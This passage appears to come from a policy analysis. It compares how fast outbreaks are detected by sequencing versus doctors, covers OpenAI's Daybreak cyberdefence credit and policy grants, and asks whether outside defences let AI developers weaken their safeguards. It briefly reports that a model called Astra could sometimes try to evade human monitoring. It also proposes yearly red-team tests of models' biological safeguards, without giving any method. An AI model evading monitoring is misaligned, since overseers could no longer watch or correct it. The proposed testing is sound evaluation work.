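| Infections double every | Infected after 3 days | Infected after 14 days | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 2,800 | 128,000 | 45 |
| 3 days | 2,000 | 25,400 | 13 |
| 7 days | 1,350 | 4,000 | 3 |
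| 30 days | 1,070 | 1,380 | 1.3 |

If doctors noticed the three-day virus on day eight, after about 6,350 infections, the fast system would still have found the outbreak at about a third of that size, but the slow system would have given no earlier warning. Sequencing has the biggest advantage over doctors when a germ spreads for a long time without making people obviously ill. But if such a germ spreads slowly, as HIV did, finding it eleven days sooner matters much less than having a system that can find it at all.

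The three days also start only when someone collects a sample. SecureBio's wastewater network has collected samples weekly, so the average wait for the next one is three and a half days. The network had 27 sites in nine states at the end of 2025. If SecureBio used all 80 weekly samples on those sites, it could sample each one nearly three times a week, and the average wait would fall to just over a day. But the sites covered only about 13 million people, around 4 per cent of Americans, and an outbreak elsewhere could grow far beyond 1,000 infections before reaching one of them. SecureBio will have to choose between sampling the same places more often and adding new ones.

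Officials also need time to respond. If they took another 30 days to act and the virus kept doubling at the same rate, about 2 million people would have caught it with the fast system and 26 million with the slow one. Both outcomes would be terrible. Cutting eleven days from the official response would prevent as many infections as cutting eleven days from the laboratory work. Funders of detection should therefore ask who will receive the alarm and what they have agreed to do about it.

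### Flaws are easier to find than to fix

Defences against cyberattacks start with finding flaws in software before attackers do. OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives approved organisations models that can review old code, check whether a suspected flaw is real, and write and test a fix. In September 2026 OpenAI extended the programme with *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), a $1 billion commitment to groups with little money for security. These include the volunteers and small teams who maintain open-source software, which other programmers can freely use and change. Helping them is an efficient use of money because one fix protects everyone who installs it.

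Utilities are harder to protect. Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026) reports that recent attacks changed the water pressure in some towns, and officials there told people to boil their water as a precaution. The disruption seems to have been limited so far. Margaret Cunningham of the security firm Darktrace told Axios that AI makes attackers faster but does not remove older problems, such as control systems that are exposed to attack or hard to update.

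AI can increase the workload at first. Suppose a model finds 100 real flaws a month at a water utility whose two engineers can safely fix a total of 10 a month. After six months, the utility has a list of 540 unfixed flaws, which would be very useful to an attacker who stole it. The model can draft the fixes, but someone still has to install them without interrupting the water supply.

For this reason, OpenAI is also running a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which sends warnings and offers help to local governments, utilities, public hospitals and schools. The pilot gives a first group of public bodies and water systems Daybreak, along with training and practical help. Hospitals have a similar organisation, whose chief security officer, Errol Weiss, told Cybersecurity Dive that subsidised access could bring essential protection where it is needed most.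 But many utilities also need more staff who understand their physical equipment, as Axios points out, and credit for an AI model does not cover salaries.

A foundation could pay those salaries, but Zaremba's plan for the OpenAI Foundation does not name any recipients for its cybersecurity money.

### Grants and product credit

Charities and companies both describe their spending on these defences as support for resilience, but recipients get quite different things:

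| Programme | Who pays | What recipients get | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio Detection | The OpenAI Foundation | Money for named work | $17.2m |
| Coefficient's biosecurity grants | Coefficient's donors | Money | Over $100m expected in 2026 |
| Policy grants, August 2026 | OpenAI, the company | Money and credit for OpenAI's models | $1m, plus up to $1m in credit |
| Daybreak for Frontline Defenders | OpenAI, the company | Subsidised use of OpenAI's products, training and technical help | $1bn |

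The August grants, described in OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026), went to 14 projects chosen from more than 400 responses. The cash averages about $71,000 per project. Nine projects are about sharing the economic benefits of AI, and five are about resilience. All of them follow from a policy paper that OpenAI published in April, and Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, presented them to Semafor. The recipients are independent and may disagree with OpenAI, but the programme also helps the company take part in a political debate about its own industry.

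One of the five is the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works to prevent nuclear and biological disasters. It will study whether laboratories and governments can legally share information across borders about what AI models can do in biology, and then design a basic system for sharing it. Hayley Severance, who helps to lead its biological programme, told Scientific American (*OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used to*) that rules differ between countries and people are unsure what they may discuss. OpenAI has not said how much the Initiative received. The six-month project seems useful, but it is only a study, and OpenAI promised all 14 projects together about a seventeenth of the cash its Foundation gave SecureBio.

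The $1 billion is mostly credit for OpenAI's own products, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders*. The company wants recipients to use the credit within six months. If a dollar's worth of service costs OpenAI 30 cents to provide, $1 billion of credit costs it $300 million. Some recipients will probably become paying customers when the credit runs out. By contrast, recipients of the OpenAI Foundation's community grants can choose any company's tools, or none.

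Credit can still be valuable. A small utility may get excellent help that it could not have afforded, and a company can offer its product much faster than a foundation can review thousands of applications. But a funder that counts the $1 billion as ordinary spending would conclude that cybersecurity has plenty of money, and might refuse to fund engineers, who cannot be paid in credit.

### Do defences let developers relax?

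Better defences could weaken safeguards in two ways. A developer might feel safer because of outside defences and ease its own safeguards while the danger is still too high. It might also cite those defences to resist lawmakers' requests for more expensive measures.

Jeff Kaufman, who handled SecureBio's talks with OpenAI, accepts that the first effect exists but thinks it is small. Developers also have to consider lawsuits, government orders, their reputations and their consciences, and he expects these to matter much more. The grant also gives them little reason to relax, since it helps society notice an attack sooner but would not prevent most of the harm, and it covers only one of several routes to a biological disaster. He adds that if making society safer did more harm than good by making developers careless, he ought to support work that visibly increases the danger to frighten people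 into acting, which he thinks would be a terrible idea.

Developers can cancel the benefit of a defence if they ease their own safeguards in response. If a defence reduces the harm from each attack by 20 per cent, society is worse off only if attacks become more than 25 per cent more frequent. If one developer's models account for half of all attacks, attacks using those models would have to rise by 50 per cent to reach that point. For a defence that reduces harm by only 5 per cent, total attacks need to rise by just over 5 per cent. The most worrying programme is therefore one that gets a lot of publicity but gives little protection, because a developer could ease its safeguards far more than that protection justifies.

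Kaufman's largest concern about the grant is that it could give OpenAI political cover. If OpenAI cites the grant to avoid expensive safety measures, he says, the public should reject the excuse. He wants people to keep pressing all the leading developers to slow down, and thinks good regulation matters even more, because no single company gains by slowing down alone.

This concern weakens Kaufman's first reply, because he expects laws and public opinion to keep safeguards strong, and political cover works by making voters and lawmakers less worried. His comparison with frightening people doesn't answer the concern either, since someone can support early detection and still prefer a donor with no stake in OpenAI, whose grant would give the company less to boast about. Kaufman's division received the money, and he offers no measurements of how developers respond to better defences. His argument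 still seems right for this grant, because few other donors could have paid for it and an early alarm would help regardless of which model the attacker had used.

The case is less clear for Daybreak, where the developer is also the donor. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the $1 billion on the day it unveiled Astra, a model which it said could sometimes try to evade human monitoring. The company was also under scrutiny for the Hugging Face breach. The timing suited OpenAI, but it does not prove that the company meant the pledge to deflect criticism. More than 100 companies had warned the week before that time to strengthen defences was running short, and OpenAI had said in August that it was slowing its development of new models while it overhauled its research and training systems.

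### Measuring whether safeguards weaken

A funder could check whether developers are relaxing their safeguards by paying one outside team to attack the biological safeguards of every major model each year. Suppose the team needs 40 hours to get dangerous help from a developer's model before a large defence programme starts, but only 15 hours when it tries again a year later. If other developers' models still take about 40 hours, the change is unlikely to come only from the team's growing skill. This would still not prove that the programme caused the change, because the developer might have relaxed its safeguards for commercial reasons. Coefficient's 2026 request included a similar idea, an organisation that would regularly test whether a well-resourced group could get around companies' safeguards. SecureBio's AI division should not be the only tester, given the grant to its colleagues.

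Developers' documents could provide more direct evidence. If a company argues in its risk report that it can release a more dangerous model because cities now monitor their wastewater, it is using the defence to replace a safeguard. That might be reasonable if the monitoring worked well enough, but the company should have to show how many infections the monitoring would prevent. To track whether developers use defence programmes as political cover, a funder could keep a public record of each time a developer mentions one while opposing a new rule.

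The funder also has to know how well the defence works. It could add harmless test material to wastewater samples without telling the laboratory, then count the days until the alarm and the number of false alarms. For utilities, the share of serious flaws they fix within a month would be a much better measure than the amount of credit they use. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) promises to measure how the company's models could increase misuse and how they improve defence, and to publish broad findings where this is safe. It sets no numerical targets, so outsiders could not easily tell if it had failed.

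Most of these comparisons need a baseline measurement taken before the programme has had much effect. SecureBio's main work under the grant lasts only until the summer of 2027, so a funder that wants to know whether safeguards weakened over that period would have to start testing them now.
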